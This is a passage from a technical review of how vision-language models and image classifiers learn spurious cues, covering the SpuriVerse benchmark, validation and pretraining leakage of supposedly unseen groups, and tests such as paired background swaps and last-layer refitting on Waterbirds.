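Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from too many images and too much text for anyone to label every cue. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding these models' spurious correlations as an ongoing challenge, because nobody knows in advance what they are. Making the models larger doesn't reliably help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models and finds that when only size changes, larger models are 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet on average, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 4.2% lower.

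One alternative is to train a model on many different spurious cues and test whether it also resists cues left out of training. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark that allows this. They collected the cues from a model's actual mistakes:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
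2. GPT-4o then attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues and named the likely cues. Human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each accepted question, a language model wrote two short descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. Yang, Lee and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue.

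This left 124 questions, each with its own cue. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, which can lead a model to answer wrongly that the weather is rainy. Each question comes with its original picture and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 items.

The last step is a strength because it changes the cue and measures the effect. But it uses only ten pictures per version. If a cue had no effect and a model got half of such pictures right, the model would still show a 30-point difference about 13% of the time. At least one of three independent models would do so about a third of the time, so some of the 124 cues may have passed by chance.

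The benchmark also uses "spurious correlation" broadly. The largest category, 37% of the questions, is visual predominance, where a model attends to the most striking object and misses others, such as someone sitting in the corner. Another 33% involve object co-occurrence, such as mistaking a person walking with ski poles for a skier, which is much closer to the correlation between birds and backgrounds.

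Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the original pictures, all scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 35.0%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 68% and 85%. The below-chance scores are less surprising given that GPT-4o had already got every original picture wrong, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes.

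For the fine-tuning experiments, Yang, Lee and colleagues used 70% of the cues for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so no test cue appeared in training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Held-out cues, original pictures | Held-out cues, generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 41.9 | 81.2 |
| Original pictures with cues | 45.6 | 45.1 | 81.4 |
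| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 38.2 | 79.8 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 64.6 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on generated pictures more than doubled accuracy on the original pictures with held-out cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy also rose on held-out cues, from 41.6% to 80.0%, and fell on ordinary questions, from 73.4% to 56.8%.

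Generated pictures outnumber the originals ten to one, so this result doesn't show that they are better training data than real ones. The 10-point gain from original pictures is uncertain because a fifth of 124 cues is only about 25 test questions. Each question is worth 4 points, so the gain amounts to two or three more correct answers. The rise to 78.4% is far too large to dismiss as a few extra correct answers.

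The split also holds out individual cues rather than whole categories, so a model tested on ski poles has probably trained on dozens of other misleading objects. The experiment therefore tests new cues of mostly familiar kinds. Training only on co-occurring objects and testing on visual predominance would be a harder test.

### A general skill or a bias against the obvious answer

Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore dominant cues in general and attend to the whole scene. But in every generated training picture, the cue points to the wrong answer, so a model could instead learn to avoid whatever answer seems most obvious. Such a model would do better on the held-out cues but worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and the results show both effects.

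The simplest version of this explanation, that Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to always avoid the answer it would previously have given, is wrong. That strategy would score at most 64.8% on the held-out original pictures, because the model was right on 35.2% of them before, and at most 18.8% on ordinary questions. The model scored 78.4% and 67.2%, so it learned something more selective.

The model could still have learned to discount any striking object, misleading or not. Pictures where the cue is correct, such as an umbrella in the rain, would help test this. A model that uses the whole scene should get them right, while one that discounts umbrellas should get them wrong. The ordinary questions are only a rough substitute, because nobody has marked which of them contain a helpful cue. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the accuracy lost on them, but reduced accuracy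 on held-out cues from 78.4% to 64.8%. If the model had learned only to read scenes, there would be no obvious reason for this trade-off.

The gain may also come from a learned preference for option B. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that B is the correct answer in over 60% of SpuriVerse questions, possibly because many are yes-or-no questions with "no" as option B, and a misleading cue usually prompts a "yes". Always choosing B would beat all 15 of the original models. Since the generated pictures keep the original questions, fine-tuning on them could teach a preference for B that helps on the held-out cues and hurts performance elsewhere. The control that used ordinary questions doesn't rule this out unless those questions have the same skew. A preference for B alone would probably not reach 78.4%, but it could account for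 much of the gain. Repeating the fine-tuning with shuffled options would show how much.

Other evidence suggests that models can resist cues without doing worse on ordinary questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues prompted models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. The prompt raised accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. None of the three models tested lost more than two points on ordinary questions. But such a warning tells the model what to look for, which a user would not normally do.

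Ye, Li and colleagues trained their system, VISTA, without any SpuriVerse questions and shuffled the answer options at test. VISTA separates perception from reasoning. A language model with no access to the image sends simple questions to a vision-language model, such as whether there is a bicycle or how many cups are on the table. The vision-language model rejects questions that require inference. To determine whether some men are assembling part of a building, the language model has to query what they are doing, and cannot get a "yes" based on the scaffolding around them.

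The table compares VISTA with Qwen2.5-VL-7B used alone. SeedBench is a benchmark of ordinary questions about everyday scenes. All the trained versions used the same 641 questions, which Ye, Li and colleagues had filtered to remove ones with easy shortcuts.

| System | SpuriVerse, shuffled | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 37.5 | 75.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.4 | 77.6 |
| Direct answer after supervised fine-tuning | 34.8 | 75.7 |
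| Step-by-step reasoning after reinforcement learning | 44.5 | 78.0 |
| VISTA, untrained | 46.3 | 68.9 |
| VISTA after reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 76.4 |

Training the vision-language model on these questions slightly lowered its accuracy on SpuriVerse, whereas training VISTA's language model raised accuracy by 7.5 points. The training questions were not selected to make the obvious answer wrong, so this gain is less likely to come from a learned bias against obvious answers. VISTA scored only about one point lower on SeedBench than untrained step-by-step reasoning. But it beat that baseline by only 6.4 points on SpuriVerse, compared with a 43-point gain from fine-tuning on generated pictures, and it uses a second model with 7 billion parameters.

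Ye, Li and colleagues also had people read the reasoning for 30 SpuriVerse questions. The readers judged that 77% of VISTA's answers did not rely on the spurious cue, compared with 43% for the vision-language model reasoning step by step. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but they give some evidence of how the system reached its answers, which accuracy on held-out cues does not measure.

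## How validation data and pretraining can reveal the unseen group

A group can be missing from the labelled training set and still influence the model. Developers may use examples of the group to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They may also train on unlabelled pictures of the group, or start from a pretrained network whose training data contained it.

### Tuning on the worst group

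Most methods have adjustable settings, such as how many times JTT repeats the examples its first model got wrong. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Lee and colleagues report worst-group test accuracy for four methods, with settings chosen either by worst-group or by average validation accuracy. The four include CVaR DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever fraction of the examples is currently hardest, and Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains one network to rely on easy cues and a second to focus on the first one's mistakes.

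| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| DivDis | 81.0 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when developers tune it by average accuracy. In Mahajan and colleagues' experiments, ERM scored 62.3 on Waterbirds and 52.0 on CelebA, so JTT tuned this way is about level with ERM on Waterbirds and below it on CelebA. The comparison is rough because the setups differ, but most of JTT's advantage seems to depend on tuning with group labels.

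In CelebA, for example, blond men are 0.9% of the training pictures. If their share of the validation set is similar, a 40-point gain in accuracy on blond men raises average accuracy by about a third of a point, and a similar drop in accuracy on everyone else cancels it.

DivDis is much less sensitive, although on CelebA it scores only 55.0 either way. When Lee and colleagues varied its penalty weights on Waterbirds, average accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution rose and fell with worst-group accuracy, so they conclude that developers can tune it without any target labels. But that held-out data still contains some exceptions to the correlation.

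All four groups are in the training set in these experiments, so the table shows the value of tuning on a rare group, not an absent one. NICO++ gives a more direct test of tuning on an absent group. In Yang and colleagues' version, the training set covers 337 of the 360 combinations of class and context, but the validation set covers all 360. Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on that validation set may therefore be chosen by accuracy on a combination that is supposed to be unseen. Mahajan and colleagues prevented this leak by deleting the 23 combinations missing from training from the validation set too.

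Mahajan and colleagues ran every method with and without the fix, on the same training data, so the difference in scores measures the effect of the leak. That effect was too small to detect, since no method's score changed by more than 3 points and some standard errors were larger than that. One likely reason is that they chose settings by accuracy averaged equally over groups, which gives the 23 combinations only 6% of the weight. They also tried only five settings per method. A developer who tuned on the worst group, with more settings to choose from, could gain more from the leak.

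### Choosing a model without the group

The argument over how to choose settings fairly comes from domain generalization, the task of training on some kinds of data (domains), such as photographs and paintings, and testing on another, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing settings is itself a learning problem and requires an assumption about how the test data relates to the training data. If a paper leaves out the rule, its results may come from tuning on the test domain, and readers may mistake better tuning for a better method.

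Their testbed, DomainBed, compares three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** holds out part of each training domain and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the combined held-out data. It assumes that the test data is similar to the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain and repeats this for each of the others. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all of them. It assumes that the training and test domains come from a common pool.
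- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark method. They limit it to 20 looks at the test domain per method and say that researchers must disclose its use.

The choice of rule matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes across domains. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

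| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM beats ERM by 12 points with oracle selection but has no lead with training-domain validation. On the other six datasets, switching from training-domain to oracle selection adds an average of only 1.2 points for ERM and 0.5 for IRM. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, also found small gains, of 0.1 to 1.3 points, on DomainNet and NICO++. In most of these datasets, the domains differ in how the images look, but knowing the domain does little to help predict the label, so settings that work on the training domains tend to work on the test domain as well. Tuning on the test distribution helps much more when the shift changes the link between a cue and the label,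 as it does in tests of spurious correlations.

The first two rules are hard to apply to missing groups. If waterbirds on land are missing from Waterbirds, training-domain validation becomes validation on the other three groups, which is what the leave-one-group-out protocol uses. Leave-one-domain-out validation would mean holding out a second group, and each choice creates a different problem. Holding out landbirds on water leaves bird and background completely correlated, holding out waterbirds on water leaves no waterbirds, and holding out landbirds on land leaves no land pictures. Leave-one-domain-out validation makes more sense on a large grid such as NICO++, where a developer could hold out 23 of the 337 training combinations to simulate the 23 missing ones.

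Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the label the model gets wrong most often, and it can be computed without group labels. Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training and compared the result with stopping at the highest worst-group accuracy. Over six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower when they stopped by worst-class accuracy and 15.0 points lower when they stopped by overall accuracy.

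This result is useful to developers who have no group labels, but it doesn't show that worst-class accuracy works for unseen groups, because Yang and colleagues hid the group labels in the validation set but kept the examples. To show what difference keeping the examples makes on Waterbirds, the next table gives the worst-class accuracy, in percent, that three simple rules would have on three validation sets.

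| Answer "waterbird" when | Same group shares as training | Standard validation set | Standard set without waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bird is a waterbird | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| the background is water | 95 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| both are true | 95 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

On the standard validation set, worst-class accuracy exposes both wrong rules without group labels, because half of each kind of bird is on the mismatched background. If waterbirds on land are removed from that set, the third rule looks perfect. No other metric would help, since the third rule and the correct one give the same answer on every remaining picture. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) similarly makes its results without group labels conditional on the validation data being representative of the test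 distribution.

Some methods don't need a group-labelled validation set. Methods that infer groups from a network's early mistakes must stop training at the right moment, which developers typically find using group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead trains the network fully, alters every training picture in a fixed way and looks for predictions that flip. Predictions flip far more often on pictures that break the correlation. Rebalancing the training data with the pictures found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. This method prevents group information from leaking in through validation, but it still needs the training set to contain pictures that break the correlation.

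Validation data can also mislead when it includes only a few examples of a group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that on one dataset with automatically inferred group labels, choosing a model by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing one at random. For one method, trying fewer configurations helped because it lowered the chance that a model relying on the shortcut would get the few rare validation images right by luck.

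### Training on target data

Methods often use validation data in training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* uses validation pictures as a reference for reweighting the training set. Its method scored 90.9% on the worst Waterbirds group with the usual 599 reference pictures and 89.8% with about 60. A few dozen pictures from the right distribution can therefore be nearly as effective as the full set, and a paper could easily mention them only as "validation data".

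Unlabelled images can matter just as much. On fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, Lee and colleagues report that DivDis with four labelled target images beat both ERM and last-layer retraining with 128. But DivDis also trained on unlabelled images of the missing groups and the baselines did not, so the result is weaker evidence that DivDis needs few examples than the label counts suggest.

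### Pretraining on the missing group

A network may have seen waterbirds on land during pretraining even if they are deleted from Waterbirds. Mahajan and colleagues start all their experiments from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. ImageNet, the usual pretraining set for a ResNet-50, has over a million labelled photographs, including some of pelicans and other waterbirds, and some of these birds are presumably on land.

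In Benoit and colleagues' tests, DivDis did far worse without pretraining, and Yang and colleagues found that larger and more diverse pretraining sets consistently raised worst-group accuracy. Neither result shows that the gains came from examples of the missing group in the pretraining data, because pretraining also gives a network better features for birds in general.

For more specific evidence, Yu and colleagues compared training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, with training the whole network. If accuracy on the test domain came mainly from the new training data, training the whole network should give higher accuracy. The table lists test domains from two datasets, ordered by their Fréchet inception distance from ImageNet. This distance is larger when two collections of images look less alike.

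| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Training only the last layer performs best on the three domains closest to ImageNet but much worse than the alternatives on the most distant ones. Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage from pretraining. That is plausible, but they also cite theory suggesting that training the whole network can distort good general features, which could also explain the result.

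Their remedy is to train from scratch or to use self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, the method RSC rose from seventh to second of ten and Fishr fell from third to eighth, although the bottom six methods were within a point of each other. But a network pretrained without labels on images of waterbirds on land has still had that group in its training data.

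The most direct test is to remove the group from the pretraining data and train again. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this for CLIP, which learns from captioned web images and had seemed unusually good at recognising objects in sketches and paintings. Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that at least 6.4% of the cleaned data, about 12 million images, were still sketches, paintings or similar renditions.

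They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and used the classifiers to select 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. CLIP trained only on these images did noticeably worse on renditions, so a good part of the original CLIP's apparent ability to generalise had come from training on the test domain. The filter had 98% precision on validation images, which would leave roughly a million images in the training set that are not clearly photographs.

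Most researchers can't retrain a web-scale model, so work since 2025 has tried other approaches. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trains CLIP on controlled mixtures that include or leave out certain styles and classes. It finds that a wider range of styles helps with both unseen styles and unseen combinations, but that CLIP still fails on some styles. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses unlearning to make a trained CLIP forget certain domains. This takes less compute than retraining, but traces of the forgotten domains may remain. *LAION-C* (2025) creates six image distortions meant to be unlike anything on the web, because web data already contains the blur and compression used in older tests. Its images were difficult for models of the time, including GPT-4o.

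Finding the group in the pretraining data does not settle how much it helped. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, searched 400 million web images for the closest match to each test image. The similarity of that match predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was alignment, which measures how close the pretrained CLIP places an image to the text of its correct label:

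$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Here f_I(I) and f_T(T) are the vectors that CLIP computes for the image and the label text before any further training. After further training on other domains, accuracy was close to perfect for images with high alignment and could be almost zero for those with low alignment. All the tested methods performed poorly on the low-alignment images, and recent methods did no better on them than older ones.

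Teterwak and colleagues call the low-alignment images "out-of-pretraining", which is misleading because alignment measures how well CLIP learned an image's label. An image can score low because it is unusual or mislabelled, even if it was in the pretraining data. The result is good evidence that these methods mostly preserve what pretraining provided, but it doesn't identify which images were unseen.

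Evidence from other kinds of data is just as mixed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a language model that answered a test problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including a typo, though none was in its input. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found all 753 test rows of one dataset, with their labels, in a training corpus. By contrast, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, 2026) found that one family of forecasting models did worse on stretches of data from its training corpus than on the comparison data. When they added exact copies of test data to the training data, the effect became detectable only after 8 to 80 exposures, and in another model it was never detectable.

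### What to disclose before calling a group unseen

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that researchers should report different kinds of independence separately. Patients from a new hospital provide an external test, but they are not unseen if the model trained on their unlabeled scans. Its example is Prov-GigaPath, a pathology model tested on 403 patients whose data was collected after the pretraining data. The dates show that pretraining did not include those patients' slides, but it could still have included similar slides from other patients.

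Papers on spurious correlations already report part of this. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for instance, sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation or not at all. But a method that uses no group labels may still use examples of every group. A paper that calls a group unseen should therefore also disclose:

- how many examples of the group were in each set used for training, including unlabelled, edited and generated ones
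- what data and what metric determined the settings and the stopping point, how many configurations the researchers tried, and whether that data included the group
- what data the network was pretrained on, whether it had labels, and how anyone checked it for the group

By this standard, the groups that Mahajan and colleagues removed are absent from the training and validation data, but possibly not from the pretraining data. The mismatched groups in Lee and colleagues' DivDis experiments are absent only from the main labelled training set. If a model's developer keeps its pretraining data secret, outside researchers can't check whether it included the group. They can claim at most that the group was absent from the data they used themselves.

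## What good accuracy on an unseen group shows about the learned relation

If a network accurately classifies a group that was absent from everything it trained on, that accuracy excludes only the rules that would have failed on that group. It does not by itself show that the network has learned the underlying relation, for instance that it tells waterbirds from landbirds by the bird itself.

### Rules that survive the test

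Suppose waterbirds on land are missing from training and a network gets nearly all of them right at test. It can't be classifying by background or answering "waterbird" only when bird and background agree, because both of these near-optimal rules score zero on this group. But a network that always answers "waterbird" would get them all right. Its low accuracy on landbirds would show this, so the score on an unseen group means little without the scores on the seen groups.

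If two rules R₁ and R₂ both predict success on the unseen group, then observing success leaves their relative odds unchanged:

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid\text{success})}{P(R_2\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

Good accuracy on the unseen group makes it more likely that the model learned the bird rule, because it eliminates some of the alternatives. It doesn't support the bird rule over any alternative that would also have produced that accuracy, so the strength of the inference depends on how many such alternatives were plausible to begin with.

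A second shortcut is one of these alternatives. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) built a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures and a faint watermark matches it in 90%. In Alavi's simplified model of such data, a trained classifier adds up the evidence from each cue, weighting each by ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the share of training pictures in which the cue matches the label. The watermark's weight is therefore ln 9, or about 2.20.

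Now suppose that the bird's appearance is only 85% reliable, which gives it a weight of 1.73, and that some method has made the classifier ignore the background. The watermark outweighs the bird whenever the two conflict, so the classifier's answer always follows the watermark. If the watermark still matches the bird in 90% of test pictures on either background, the classifier scores 90% on all four groups of bird and background, including any that were missing from training. Its worst-group accuracy would be excellent even though the bird's appearance never affects its answer.

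Real networks recognise birds better than this, so the effect on Alavi's photographs was smaller. Alavi replaced the training backgrounds at random, so they no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy over all combinations of misleading cues rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because backgrounds that matched the label had previously helped offset the misleading watermark.

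The effect was much larger when Alavi trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with eight artificial cues, such as tints and borders. Training a network to ignore four of the cues lowered its accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other cues were misleading. Robustness to the cues that an experimenter tests is therefore not evidence of robustness to other cues, and gaining it can make a network less robust to them.

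### The same accuracy from different rules

The score may not even show whether a network uses the tested cue. Few networks classify every picture correctly, partly because some Waterbirds labels are wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. A score of 84% on waterbirds on land could come from a network that ignores the background but has trouble recognising some birds, or from one that recognises birds better but also uses the background.

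In the formula from Park and colleagues, accuracy is Φ((c − s)/2) on mismatched pictures and Φ((c + s)/2) on matched ones, where c and s are again the effects of the bird and the background on the classifier's score. The table compares a classifier with c = 2 and s = 0, one with c = 3 and s = 1, and one that always gives the same answer. The last two columns show results for the same waterbird on both backgrounds, assuming that all remaining variation in the score comes from the bird. All numbers are percentages.

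| Classifier | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Right on both backgrounds | Answer changes with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the background (c = 2, s = 0) | 84 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Better at birds, uses the background (c = 3, s = 1) | 84 | 98 | 84 | 14 |
| Always "waterbird" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds can distinguish the first two classifiers, and so can the share of birds for which the answer changes with the background. Accuracy on waterbirds on land can't distinguish them. Neither can the share of birds that a classifier gets right on both backgrounds, because reliance on the background and difficulty in recognising birds both lower that share.

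### Changing only the background

A paired test presents the same bird on two backgrounds and compares the network's outputs, so any change in the output must come from whatever the experimenter changed. Comparing accuracy across groups isolates the effect of the background less well, because the groups usually contain different birds, and some may be harder to classify than others.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalises passing such a test. If X(z) is the picture as it would be with background z, a classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the background when

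$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

This condition describes only the effect of the background. The classifier that always answers "waterbird" satisfies it, and so does the one that follows the watermark. A paired test can therefore show that the background doesn't affect the answers, but showing that the bird does affect them requires accuracy on both kinds of bird.

An unchanged answer also doesn't mean that the background had no influence. In an example from Alavi, the bird contributes 1.0 to the score for the correct label, and two shortcuts each contribute 0.8 when they match the label and −0.8 when they don't. When both shortcuts match, the score is 2.6. Reversing either one lowers the score to 1.0, which is still positive, so the answer stays the same. A test that changes one shortcut at a time would therefore detect neither. Reversing both lowers the score to −0.6 and makes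 the answer wrong.

In the experiment with eight cues, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, because the other seven cues outweighed whichever one Alavi altered. A test that measured the change in the network's score found all eight.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also measured how the background influences label probabilities rather than final answers. Their index of remaining influence is zero when removing the background makes no difference. On Waterbirds, ERM had an index of 0.89 and a worst-group accuracy of 75.8%. Group DRO reached 91.0% accuracy on the worst group, but its index was still 0.64. DFR was similar, with 89.8% accuracy and an index of 0.61. A network can therefore do well on its worst group while the background still affects its output considerably.

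The exact values are hard to interpret. Wang and Lu's index divides the corrected prediction's distance from the background-free prediction by the original prediction's distance from it. An uncorrected network compared with itself would score 1, yet ERM scores 0.89. Wang and Lu also keep only pictures on which removing the cue has a large enough effect, so the index probably overstates the cue's influence on a typical picture.

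Paired tests also depend on the quality of the edit. Even pasting a bird onto a new scene leaves everything inside the cut-out the same, possibly including traces of the original water. When Alavi used an image generator to change backgrounds, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. In the remaining pairs, a network could seem unaffected by the background simply because its type had not changed.

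The test can also wrongly flag harmless edits, because a large edit can change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. When Alavi used generic pixel changes as the comparison, the test flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. It flagged none when Alavi used harmless edits as the comparison instead. A paired test on Waterbirds should therefore compare the effect of switching from forest to lake with the effect of switching from one forest to another.

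### Refitting the last layer to find unused features

Low accuracy on an unseen group is as easy to misread as high accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds with both mismatched groups removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned features that distinguished the birds, but the background influenced its predictions more when the two conflicted.

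Removing a cue is not always a fair test of what a network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures in which the spurious cue was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. Blacking out that half doesn't necessarily neutralise the cue, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty half as a likely 1.

Refitting the last layer on balanced held-out images, as DFR does, avoids the problem because it does not change the images. If accuracy on the worst group rises sharply, the features needed to classify that group were already available, and the original last layer weighted them badly.

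*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses this procedure to compare ERM with methods designed for robustness. All groups were present in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent before and after refitting, with early stopping for group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
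| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |

Group DRO's 22-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds disappears after refitting, and so does most of its 47-point lead on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly learns a better weighting of the features rather than better features. Its high score is therefore evidence about which features the network uses, but doesn't show that the network has learned more about birds than one trained with ERM.

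The procedure can also reveal missing features. Alavi refitted last layers on pictures with randomised cues. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, refitting on the watermarked Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from training the whole network on such pictures. With a network trained from scratch on a four-cue version of the cats-and-dogs task, refitting reached only 19.0%, while training the whole network reached 71.3%. Alavi concludes that the second network never represented the animal. This may be too strong, since DFR reached 43.6% on the same task, but the contrast with the pretrained network is very large.

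A high score after refitting the last layer doesn't show whether the network learned its features from the training set or in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer, without training the network on the Waterbirds training set. It scored 88.2% on the worst group. ConvNeXt, a larger network, scored 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only about 56% after refitting. On this dataset, the procedure largely measures what the network learned in pretraining, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

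As a control for the same problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the digits 0 and 1, then refitted its last layer for tasks it had not trained on. It scored 92.5% at telling 7 from 9 and 92.1% at telling coats from dresses, but only 61.4% at telling cars from trucks. Features learned for one task can be good enough for another, so a refitted network's score needs to be compared with that of a network that had no reason to learn the core feature.

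The result of refitting also depends on the held-out set. Hill and colleagues varied the group balance of the training and held-out sets and found that refitting tended to beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced. A poor score after refitting doesn't show that the features are absent if the held-out set also lacks waterbirds on land. If the held-out set includes them, the refitted network's accuracy still doesn't show how the original network used its features.

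A network can have a feature without consistently using it, as Kirichenko and colleagues' results under complete correlation show. They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious attribute. Without the mismatched groups, the training labels are the same for both tasks, so the two experiments describe essentially the same kind of network. It scored 94% on birds without backgrounds and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. On ordinary pictures, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for the bird and 36.1% for the background. The network had learned both relations but followed neither consistently, so there is no single answer to which one it had learned.

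### A worked case: does group DRO find invariant relationships?

In the TU Delft bachelor's thesis *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization for Solving Out-Of-Domain Generalization*, Guan (2022) used a paired test to examine whether group DRO finds a relation between bird and label that holds on any background. Guan cut out the birds used in Waterbirds and put them on plain green or blue backgrounds. In training, the share of landbirds on green and of waterbirds on blue ranged from 50% (no correlation) to 90%. At test, each of 5,794 birds appeared once on each colour, and Guan counted the birds that a network classified correctly both times. The table gives these counts as percentages, averaged over three training sets.

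| Birds on the matching colour in training | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.40 | 95.76 | 16.4 |
| 60% | 83.51 | 95.36 | 11.9 |
| 70% | 78.43 | 94.48 | 16.1 |
| 80% | 78.03 | 91.73 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 68.69 | 84.27 | 15.6 |

Guan concludes that group DRO can find invariant relationships, but that its ability to do so is limited when the spurious correlation is strong.

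The paired design rules out some alternatives. A network that classified purely by colour would get every bird right in one colour and wrong in the other, for a score of zero. With no correlation in training, group DRO got about 5,548 birds right in both colours. The test set has only 4,510 landbirds, so at least 1,038 of the birds it got right must be waterbirds, which is 81% of the waterbirds. Group DRO had clearly learned something about the birds that worked in both colours. At 90% correlation, the same calculation shows only that it got at least 29% of the waterbirds right in both colours.

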